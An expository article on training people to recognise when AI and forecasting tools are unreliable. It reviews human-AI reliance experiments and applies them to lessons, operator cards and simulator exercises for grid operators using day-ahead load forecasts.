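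In one task people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. In some conditions the screen advised people, case by case, whether to use the AI. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
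| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lesson and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lesson raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons) and had no effect on the exam questions. People used the AI's answer more after the traffic-light lesson, pressing the button for it on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. More use alone can't explain the gain, because people and the AI were almost equally accurate, and swapping some of their own answers for the AI's at random would have left people near 79%. Either they learned which images to leave to the AI, or the practice made them better at spotting traffic lights.

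To rule out practice as the explanation, Mozannar and colleagues gave another group a simpler lesson with examples and feedback but no descriptions, using cases chosen by a different program. That group reached 80.4%, which was neither significantly better than no lesson nor clearly worse than the full lesson. It scored 2.2 points below the full-lesson group, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment doesn't show whether the descriptions mattered.

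Everyone in these experiments, with or without a lesson, first read a one-page summary much like a model card. The summary for the traffic-light task listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. People can't use these figures to decide when to trust the AI, because they would need to know already whether the image contained a traffic light, which is the question they are trying to answer.

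### Predicting a failure and doing better

Why did the same kind of lesson help with traffic lights and not with exam questions? Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed its uncertainty already, and that the gap between people and the AI was too wide. A calculation shows why the gap matters. Suppose a lesson teaches people to set the tool aside in some condition. Their overall accuracy then changes by

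q × r × (b − a)

Here q is the share of cases where the condition occurs, r is the share of those cases where the lesson makes people set the tool aside, a is the tool's accuracy in the condition, and b is the accuracy of whatever people use instead.

Suppose one subject makes up 20% of the questions on an exam, the AI gets only 55% of them right, and the lesson leads people to answer half of them themselves instead of using the AI's answers. If people get 75% of those right, their overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2 points. If they get only 45% right, it falls by one point, even though the lesson correctly taught them where the AI is weak, because they are less accurate than the AI on that subject.

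This is a good reason to measure separately whether people can predict a failure. To do this, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, repeated the 2023 exam study with the same questions and descriptions. Instead of answering the questions, participants only said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain.

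The 20 participants were mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Each participant judged 20 questions, took the lesson, and then judged the same 20 again. Eighteen improved, and the effect was large (d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). These figures are consistent if d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, since 0.88 × √20 gives a test statistic of 3.9, which corresponds to a p of about 0.0009.

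The same descriptions that had no effect on exam scores did help people predict where the AI would fail. Stringham and colleagues conclude that the 2023 result understated what such lessons can teach. That is plausible, but their experiment had no group that judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some people may have improved because they had already thought about the questions once. It also isn't surprising that people decline to use the AI for a calculation just after reading that it is bad at calculations. The test would have been harder with different questions in the second round and some delay before it.

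Part of the gain may also come from the scoring. Stringham and colleagues added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the lesson too widely. The right response to these was apparently "uncertain". The score on them was zero before the lesson, when nobody could know what the descriptions covered, and 63% afterwards. If each person's 20 questions included these five, the five alone raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the rest, so these five questions could account for most of the gain.

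It is useful to know when a lesson doesn't cover the present case. An operator who has learned about ice and snow, for example, should recognise that the lesson doesn't cover wildfire smoke. But recognising this is different from knowing that the tool will fail, and a single score combines the two.

### Rules applied in the wrong place

The average also hides large losses. For four subjects, people predicted the AI's failures less accurately after the lesson than before:

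| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lesson covered general facts and elementary mathematics, but none of the four subjects where results got worse. People seem to have matched those subjects to the closest description in the lesson. They were told that the AI did well on sociology, and moral scenarios may have looked like sociology to them. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson and only three afterwards. They probably also took statistics and machine learning for the "quantitative calculations" that the AI was bad at, and so rejected the AI when it would have been right.

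These losses partly answer the objection that there was no comparison group. Seeing a question twice might make people a little better at judging it, but it wouldn't make their predictions so much worse in the way that misreading the description would. The lesson almost certainly changed people's minds, though on some subjects the change was for the worse.

Applying a rule too broadly can lose more accuracy than applying it correctly gains. Suppose a failure condition covers 10% of cases, where the tool is right 50% of the time and the fallback 75%. If people always switch to the fallback in those cases, overall accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. But if they also switch in another 20% of cases that look similar, where the tool is right 90% of the time and the fallback still 75%, they lose 3 points and end up 0.5 points below where they were before the lesson.

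Operators could correctly remember almost any rule about a tool's failures and still apply it too broadly. Someone who has learned that solar forecasts run too high after snow might cut the forecast after a light dusting that melts by nine in the morning. An operator taught to expect less load when schools close in a storm might also lower the forecast for a public holiday, even though the model has an input for holidays and has already lowered it. Someone who knows that a security tool is unreliable after unusual switching might ignore it because of an outage 500 kilometres away that hardly affects local flows.

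How well someone has described the condition probably matters too. Stringham and colleagues scored automatically written descriptions from 1 to 5 on how closely they matched known weak spots. The method from the 2023 experiment never averaged above 3.25. It described abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could describe almost any exam question. A simpler method, which gave a language model the AI's wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to 4 on several sets of questions. But vague descriptions can't fully explain why the 2023 lesson failed to raise exam scores, because people predicted failures better after reading the same descriptions.

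Even with perfect descriptions, a lesson can cover only errors that follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least one time in three. They found five such types for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. Trainers may therefore have less to teach about better tools, since most of the remaining errors are scattered across cases where the tool is usually right.

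### When people learn only that the tool can fail

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether practice at finding a tool's faults helps people learn when to doubt it. They recruited 234 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice with the words that had influenced it, and gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews.

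Between two sets of ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants practiced finding the tool's mistakes on eight reviews. They corrected the highlighted words, marked whether the advice was right, and learned what they had missed. The rest judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

Afterwards the fault-finders did slightly worse. These are the averages:

| | Before practice | After practice |
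| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 36% | 39% |

The last row is calculated from the share who kept their own correct answer. In cases where people at first disagreed with the AI, the previous section's gap between following right advice and following wrong advice was about 2 points before the practice and −9 points after it. People had little idea when to change their minds before the practice, and practice at finding faults did not improve this.

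The practice may not have caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared the changes in all the groups, including the one that had no feedback, they found no significant differences. Tiredness could explain some of the drop, because people spent an average of 51 minutes on the study. The experiment is better evidence that this kind of practice doesn't help than that it does harm.

Two features of the practice probably made it less effective. First, the AI was wrong in half of the practice cases but only a fifth of the real ones. People already underestimated the AI, guessing that it got about six reviews in ten right, and the practice could only reinforce that. Second, the practice didn't connect the errors to any condition that people could recognise. A session made up of PJM's ten worst forecasting days would have the same faults. Dispatchers would learn only that the forecast can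 be badly wrong, which they already knew, and might trust it less on mild days.

If people misapply detailed rules and finding faults only makes them warier, trainers could leave out the tool's failures and teach people that they remain responsible. Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez compared two kinds of training for drivers using assistance systems that control a car's speed and keep it in its lane. One taught the systems' limitations, and the other stressed the driver's responsibility for the driving. DeGuzman and Donmez concluded in 2022 that drivers don't need to learn all the limitations.

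This makes sense for driving. A car can meet far more unusual situations than anyone could memorise, and a driver who keeps watching the road can usually see trouble and take over within seconds. Some grid tools are similar, because an operator who has to approve each switching action can check it first, whatever might have made it wrong.

A day-ahead forecast is different because its errors often show up too late to act on. Grid operators already know they are responsible for the grid, and reminding them doesn't help them work out which of tomorrow's hours to worry about. They probably need to learn some specific conditions in which forecasts are unreliable, although the driving research is a reason to keep the list short.

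### What the more successful lessons had in common

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as this table shows:

| Experiment | What people had to recognise | Practice with feedback | Alternative to the tool | Effect on performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masalonis, aircraft conflicts | One kind of traffic | Not reported | Controllers' own judgment | No overall difference |
| Woroch and colleagues, storm routes | Two labels, visible in advance | Yes | Inspecting other routes | Better when busy |
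| Mozannar and colleagues (2021), passages | Nine topics | Yes | Reading the passage | No overall difference |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2023), traffic lights | Up to ten kinds of image | Yes | Own eyes, about as accurate as the AI | Better by 5.4 points |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2023), exams | Seven kinds of question or answer | Yes | Own knowledge, 20 points worse than the AI | None |
| He and colleagues, hotel reviews | No particular condition | Yes | Own reading, less accurate than the AI | None, or slightly worse |

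People received feedback in nearly every experiment, including those where the lesson failed, so feedback may be necessary but clearly isn't enough. Whether people had a good alternative to the tool predicts the results better. They had a reasonably good one in both experiments where performance improved, but not in the exam and hotel-review studies.

The effect of the number of conditions is harder to judge. The rule about storm routes was very short, and people could tell from the screen whether it applied. But the traffic-light lesson covered up to ten kinds of image and still worked, perhaps because people could recognise each kind at a glance. Making conditions easy to recognise may therefore matter more than keeping them few. The six experiments can't settle this because they differ in their tasks, participants and tools. Settling it would require an experiment that changed only the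 number of conditions, or only how easy they were to recognise.

Grid operators would have some advantages over most of these participants. "Freezing drizzle in the forecast" is easier to recognise than a machine-made description of a kind of exam question, and experienced operators know enough about weather and power plants to judge where a rule stops applying. But the online participants and students took their test right after the lesson, while an operator might go eight months between the lesson and the first icy night.

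Operators also have an option that the laboratory tasks left out. Someone facing an exam question has to choose between the AI's answer and their own, but a dispatcher who doubts the wind forecast can keep it and hold another 500 MW in reserve. In the formula, b then depends on how much reserve is available and what it costs, rather than on whether the operator can out-predict the model. A lesson could help in a control room even if operators forecast less accurately than the tool, provided they know which nights to be careful and don't pay for extra reserve on all the others.

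## How can a lesson on a tool's limits be built and tested?

A trainer can build a lesson on a forecasting tool from the tool's past errors. The trainer looks for conditions in which the errors recur and chooses which of those conditions to teach. The trainer then gives operators a cue and an action for each one, lets them practise in a simulator, and tests them. Stringham and colleagues describe a similar sequence for language models, which starts with sorting a model's right and wrong answers and ends with testing the people who learned the pattern. Control-room training also has to teach an action, because a dispatcher who doubts a forecast still has to decide how many plants to start.

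### Collecting the errors

The log needs one row for every forecast, including the good ones. PJM's published list of bad days in January 2026 includes the 20th, the day after a public holiday, when load was lower than forecast. The list doesn't show how the forecast did after other holidays, so this one miss doesn't establish "the day after a holiday" as a failure condition. Such lists leave out most days. Smoker and Kimmel (2026) report in the August *System Operations Report* that PJM's peak-hour error averaged 1.77% in July 2026.

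The trainer also has to define a bad forecast, and the choice can change the lesson. Smith and Kimmel list days with an error above 3% at the peak hour, and they also give the average error over all hours of those days:

| January 2026 | Error at the peak hour | Average error over the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January | 3.56% | 1.74% |
| 20 January | 4.07% | 2.01% |
| 27 January | 7.65% | 4.59% |
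| 28 January | 5.41% | 4.24% |

If the trainer applied the 3% limit to the daily average error, the log would include only the two storm days and omit the error after the holiday. Peak-hour error is the better measure for dispatchers who plan around the peak. A sensible limit is the size of error that the usual reserve can't absorb.

Each row should give the time when the forecast was made, since later forecasts have newer weather data. Smith and Kimmel measure the forecast as it stood at 6 p.m. the day before. The row should also keep the model's own output separate from the staff's corrections, because a log of corrected forecasts would mix the tool's errors with the staff's. At PJM, dispatchers modify the short-term load forecast throughout their shift (PJM, 2023).

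Measuring how a tool performs in rare conditions takes many years of data, but few tools stay the same for that long. One solution is a backcast, in which engineers run the current version of the model on past days. They have to leave those days out of its training data, or it will look better than it is. They also have to give it the weather forecasts that were available at the time, not the recorded weather.

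### Finding conditions that recur

Some candidate conditions come from the vendor, if it has filled in the checklist, and others from the forecasting team. PJM's slides list six causes of error: wrong weather forecasts, sudden changes in weather, holidays, daylight saving time changes, rooftop solar, and human behaviour that the forecasters can't see. Operators can find holidays and clock changes on a calendar, but they can't know in advance that a weather forecast is wrong, so the trainer has to find a warning sign, such as disagreement between weather providers.

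The first severe cold of the season is another candidate. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), which reviews a cold spell from 12 to 16 December 2025, lists modelling the load in the first cold weather event among PJM's challenges. Anyone can recognise the condition, but it occurs only once a year. Temperatures during that spell were also lower than forecast, so it is unclear how much of the load forecast error came from the model.

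Operators may know of conditions in which a tool is unreliable that nobody has recorded. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how UK air traffic controllers learn the weaknesses of their tools, including one that warns when aircraft may come too close together. They watched controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers.

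The controllers had learned mostly from experience. One recalled that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that controllers had to get good at filtering these out. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" and was careful with the rest, having "been caught out here before". Controllers also shared tips within their shift teams. Procter and Rouncefield call the resulting mental map of where a tool deserves more or less trust "trust contours".

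The study didn't check whether the controllers' maps were correct. Different shift teams also used the tools in different ways, so what one team learns may not reach the next. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers will need formal training in the strengths and weaknesses of new AI tools, and that informal learning is just as important. Grid operators probably need formal training even more, because a load forecast may fail badly only a few days a year, while a controller soon finds out that a conflict alert was false and may see several in a shift. A trainer could ask each crew when they distrust the forecast, then check their answers against the log.

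### Choosing what to teach

Stringham and colleagues define two measures for comparing conditions. For a forecast, they are:

coverage = bad forecasts under the condition / all bad forecasts

error ratio = bad forecasts under the condition / good forecasts under the condition

Coverage shows how much of the problem a condition accounts for, and the error ratio shows how strongly the condition points to a bad forecast. In an invented log of ten years, or 3,650 daily peak forecasts, 50 forecasts were bad:

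| Condition | Times it occurred | Bad | Good | Coverage | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold front on a holiday | 12 | 9 | 3 | 18% | 3 |
| Temperature below 20°F | 100 | 25 | 75 | 50% | 0.33 |

The cold front on a holiday deserves a firm rule, an action that operators take every time. For temperatures below 20°F, a caution is enough, and operators can rely on the forecast after a quick check. If they set the forecast aside on every such day, they would reject a good forecast three times out of four.

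The right response also depends on the cost of the action and the direction of the error. Suppose that starting an extra plant costs $40,000, and that having it ready saves $100,000 when the forecast is badly low. Of the 9 bad forecasts on the 12 holidays with a cold front, 8 were too low, so starting the plant on every such holiday saves an average of 8/12 × $100,000, or about $67,000, which is more than the $40,000 cost. Of the 25 bad forecasts on the 100 days below 20°F, 14 were too low, so the average saving is only 14/100 × $100,000 = $14,000. A phone call to the meteorologist costs almost nothing and makes sense in both conditions. If a shortage would cost more than about $286,000, starting the plant would also pay on every day below 20°F.

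In their study, Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. That threshold would exclude the temperature condition, even though this condition covers half of all the bad forecasts. The researchers note that even a ratio of 0.33 may deserve attention where errors are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis, and suggest setting thresholds with the people affected. In a control room, those would be the dispatchers and the forecasting team.

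High coverage can also mean that a condition is too broad. "Winter" might cover nearly all the bad forecasts in the log, but also hundreds of good ones. The trainer can often improve a broad condition by splitting it. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 days below 20°F, the weather providers had disagreed by more than 5°F the afternoon before, and that 15 of those 20 forecasts were bad. The error ratio is then 15/5, or 3, when the providers disagree and 10/70, or 0.14, when they agree. Operators can see the disagreement in time to act on it, so it is a much better cue than temperature alone.

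Coverage figures can't be added when conditions overlap, because some bad forecasts would be counted twice. If 5 of the 9 bad holiday forecasts also fell on days below 20°F, the two conditions together cover 9 + 25 − 5 = 29 bad forecasts, or 58% of the total instead of 68%.

Twelve cases are weak evidence for a firm rule. If 9 of 12 forecasts are bad, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 43% to 95%, or an error ratio between 0.75 and 17. For 25 out of 100, the interval is only 17% to 35%. These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but one cold front can spoil the forecasts for both Christmas Eve and Christmas Day. PJM's misses on 23 and 24 December 2022 came from one storm, and its misses on 27 and 28 January 2026 came from another. If the 12 cases came from only seven fronts, the interval should be wider than 43% to 95%.

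A trainer who tries enough combinations will also find some that mean nothing. If the 50 bad forecasts fell on random days, any group of four days would have about one chance in 900 of including two or more of them. Among 1,000 four-day combinations like "windy Mondays in early March", at least one would probably have an error ratio of 1 or more by luck. The trainer can guard against this by looking for conditions in half of the log and checking them in the other half, and by asking the forecasters for a physical reason. Luck can't explain 9 bad forecasts out of 12, so the cold front on a holiday is almost certainly a real failure condition, though nobody knows exactly how often the forecast fails in it.

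### The operator card

The one-page card below shows the results for a fictional company with a winter peak of about 20 GW. The rows on school closures and missing inputs come from the company's forecasting team and the vendor, and have no error counts yet.

| Cue | Likely error | Check | Fallback | Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold front due on a public holiday | Bad 3 times in 4; nearly always too low | Is the front arriving earlier or colder than forecast? | Forecast from similar past days; start one extra plant | Load forecaster, before the deadline for starting plants |
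| Below 20°F, weather providers more than 5°F apart | Bad 3 times in 4; direction unknown | Which provider has been closest since midnight? | Plan for both the highest and the lowest load | Meteorologist |
| Below 20°F, weather providers agree | Bad 1 time in 8; direction unknown | Compare thermometers with the forecast every hour | Keep the forecast | Meteorologist, if readings are more than 3°F off |
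| Schools close after the forecast comes out | Morning peak too high; size unknown | Closure announcements from 10 p.m. | Delay any plant start that can wait | Shift supervisor |
| Amber label: an input is missing | Size and direction unknown | Time stamps of the inputs | Last forecast before the label appeared | Data support desk |
| None of these | Bad less than 1 day in 150 | Compare load so far with the forecast | Keep the forecast | Load forecaster, if load is more than 3% off |

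The last row matters because operators should rely on the tool on ordinary days. Operators also need to know what to do when two cues conflict. If schools close as a cold front arrives on the eve of a holiday, one cue suggests that the forecast is too high and the other that it is too low. Operators should then treat the direction of the error as unknown and call the forecaster. The card should carry the tool's version number and an expiry date, since an update can make any row wrong.

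The fallback column is often the hardest to fill. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people who know they shouldn't use a tool but can't do the task without it. Dispatchers at PJM, though, have several alternatives. *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, from PJM, describes eight load models for different situations. PJM's Similar Day Lookup, which suggests past days for the operator to choose from, often does best on holidays. PJM's slides also describe two neural networks set up for sudden changes in weather.

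A fallback can have the same weakness as the tool it replaces. A similar-day forecast relies on past days with similar conditions, and PJM had very few that resembled Winter Storm Elliott. The similar-day forecast also depends on the same weather forecast, so if the temperature is wrong, it will match the wrong days. The trainer should test the fallback on the same log. If the similar-day forecast was bad on 8 of the 12 holidays with a cold front, switching to it gains almost nothing, and the rule is useful mainly for the extra plant it calls for.

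The 3°F limit would not suit a summer card. PJM's slides show load changing by about 2,600 MW per degree on hot days and by 400 to 1,300 MW per degree at other temperatures. A 3°F temperature error could therefore mean a load error of about 7,800 MW in a heatwave, but at most about 3,900 MW otherwise.

### Practising in a simulator

In its white paper on machine learning in control rooms, NERC advises companies to train operators with realistic simulation and to teach them that a tool's past reliability may not hold in the future. An exercise can do both by showing operators the same forecasting tool succeeding in some cases and failing in others.

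Suppose the date in the simulator is 23 December and the operator has to plan for Christmas Eve. In both runs the screen shows a forecast peak of 17.0 GW and a temperature of 14°F, and all the weather providers agree. The operator has 20 minutes to decide whether to start an extra 1,500 MW plant. During that time, the operator can read the weather bulletin, look up thermometer readings, and phone an instructor who plays a meteorologist or load forecaster.

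In one run, the bulletin shows a cold front arriving on Christmas Eve, and the actual peak is 18.4 GW. In the other run, the cold arrived two days ago and the weather is steady, and the peak is 17.1 GW. The operator can tell the two apart only by checking when the front arrives, as the card recommends. The instructor scores the decision like this:

| | Plans on the forecast alone | Starts the extra plant |
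| --- | --- | --- |
| Front arrives on the holiday, forecast 1.4 GW too low | Over-reliance | Correct |
| Cold has already settled in, forecast right | Correct | Under-reliance |

With only the first run, an operator who starts an extra plant every time the temperature drops would get a perfect score. These invented results for 20 operators show why a trainer needs both:

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right forecasts followed minus wrong ones followed |
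| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any lesson | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 85% − 70% = 15 points |
| After a lesson that only causes alarm | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 35% − 20% = 15 points |
| After a lesson with a usable cue | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 80% − 25% = 55 points |

Both lessons reduce over-reliance by about the same amount, but after the first one the operators are no better at telling a good forecast from a bad one.

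One pair of runs can't show whether an operator has learned the cue, because someone guessing at random gets both decisions right a quarter of the time. With three pairs, the chance of guessing all six decisions correctly falls to 1 in 64. Half of the operators should start with the run in which the forecast fails, so that nobody can guess the pattern from a colleague. The instructor should also note whether the operator looked at the bulletin before deciding, to help distinguish knowledge from luck.

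The two runs don't test for some mistakes that a lesson can cause. An operator might apply the holiday rule to a cold front on an ordinary Tuesday, when the tool is usually accurate, so the set should include such a day. It should also include a failure that isn't on the card, such as one caused by wildfire smoke lowering demand, to see whether operators still compare the load with the forecast. Since the tool will fail far more often in the simulator than in real life, the instructor should tell operators how often it really fails.

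Tools that recommend switching or other actions are harder to score, because an operator can often solve the problem in several ways. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a method for this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In their grid simulation, a neural network recommends how to prevent overloads or voltage problems if a piece of equipment fails. They measure how long the operator takes, how much the operator changes on the grid, and how far the grid remains outside its limits afterwards. They also use questionnaires to measure trust and workload, and a chest sensor to record variation in heartbeat, which tends to shrink as mental effort rises.

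Wenskovitch and colleagues tried the method with only one pilot participant, so their work shows how such a test could run but not how operators in general respond to the tool. To measure over-reliance, a trainer could insert a recommendation known to be bad and check whether the operator leaves the grid in a better state than the recommendation would have. To measure under-reliance, the trainer could insert a good recommendation and check whether the operator leaves the grid in a worse state than following it would have.

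A company could find out whether the lesson works by teaching half its crews in October and the other half in November, and testing everyone in between. This costs little more than teaching them all at once, and it shows how much of the improvement comes from the lesson rather than from getting used to the simulator.

### Fitting the lesson into required training

Grid operators in North America already have a training process that could include all this. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, the text of standard PER-005-2, explains that a systematic approach determines what skills a task needs, what training would provide them, whether the learner can do the task acceptably, and whether the training is effective. Its requirements match most of the steps:

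| Requirement | What the company must do | How the lesson fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1.1 | List its "Real-time reliability-related tasks" and review the list every calendar year | Include judging the forecast in the task of balancing supply and demand |
| R1.2 | Design training materials from the list | Error log, card and simulator runs |
| R1.3 | Deliver the training | Briefing and practice |
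| R1.4 | Evaluate the programme every calendar year and make the changes needed | Update the error counts and remove conditions that no longer apply |
| R3 | Verify "at least once" that each person can do each assigned task, and again within six months of a change to the task | Scored runs |
| R4 | Use simulation for emergency training, if it has certain critical operating limits | Add a forecast failure to an existing storm drill |

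NERC also advises that a standard for acceptable performance should be measurable or observable. "Understands the limits of the load forecast" is neither, so a better standard would be "Given a day-ahead forecast and a cue on the card, complete the listed check and record a decision before the deadline for starting plants."

A company could comply with the standard and still teach none of this. The task list covers real-time work, so a company might leave out a day-ahead forecast. The standard lists trainee feedback as an example of evidence that a company has evaluated its programme, but operators can enjoy a lesson without making better decisions afterwards. The time limits are also too long for a tool that changes. If an update in December alters how operators should use the forecast, the company has until June, after the winter is over, to verify that they can use it correctly. The company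 has no deadline if it doesn't treat the update as a change to the task.

PJM's published training material covers part of what such a lesson needs. Its *Load Forecasting & Weather* (2019), a lesson for transmission operators, has three objectives: to identify the relationship between load and weather, to describe how the duration of the weather affects load, and to identify the possible effects of human behaviour. An operator who has met them is well prepared to understand why a cold front on a holiday causes trouble, but the objectives don't cover how the forecasting tool handles it.

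PJM's 2023 slides come closer to a lesson on a tool's limits. They match the models to normal days, holidays, drastic weather changes, extreme temperatures, and high humidity or wind, and they list dispatcher training among the ways to reduce errors. They don't give the size, direction or frequency of errors under each condition, or an action for the dispatcher to take. A trainer with access to PJM's forecast log could add most of this information.

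### Time, memory and unknown failures

The lesson would take operators off shift for 90 minutes each, with a half-hour briefing and four 15-minute runs, or 60 hours a year for a company with 40 operators. PER-005-2 doesn't reserve time for it. NERC removed an earlier minimum of 32 hours of emergency training, on the grounds that each company should set the hours based on its own analysis.

A firm rule may not need much teaching, because the company can write it into the procedure for starting plants. In the invented log, starting an extra plant on all 12 holidays with a cold front would have cost $480,000 and saved $800,000, a net gain of $320,000, or $32,000 a year. The company can then reserve training time for conditions that call for judgment and cover them in the storm drills it already runs. If no condition in the log has a useful error ratio, the company should skip the lesson.

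Experience is a poor substitute for training when failures are this rare. The two conditions in the log account for 29 bad forecasts in ten years. If five crews shared the shifts equally, each crew would see one about every 21 months, so an operator could work for several years and see only two or three.

Because of that rarity, operators are also likely to forget the lesson before they need it. The company can reduce this problem by keeping the card at the desk and having operators go through it at shift handover whenever the weather report includes one of the card's cues. The forecasting software could also display the right row automatically, as it would a warning about unusual inputs. Operators then only have to remember how to use the card. Keeping the list short also helps, since Stringham and colleagues note that five failure patterns are a greater mental burden than one. The trainer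 can drop the rows with the lowest coverage first, unless the errors they cover are especially dangerous. A practice run each autumn would show which rows operators still use correctly.

It's true that nobody can list unknown failures. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't discover a pattern that is missing from the data. In the invented log, 21 of the 50 bad forecasts fell under neither condition, and a new kind of storm or a new group of data centres could cause others. Operators might therefore assume that a day without a cue carries no risk. The trainer can tell them how many of the past failures the card doesn't cover. Operators can also use the check in the card's last row, comparing the load so far with the forecast, which works whatever the cause.

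That check comes too late to start a large plant, so it can't replace the company's daily reserve, but it does give the trainer new material. When an operator finds a large error that the card didn't predict, the forecasting team can add it to the log with that day's weather, calendar, grid outages and missing inputs. After three or four similar cases, the team may have a new condition to test.
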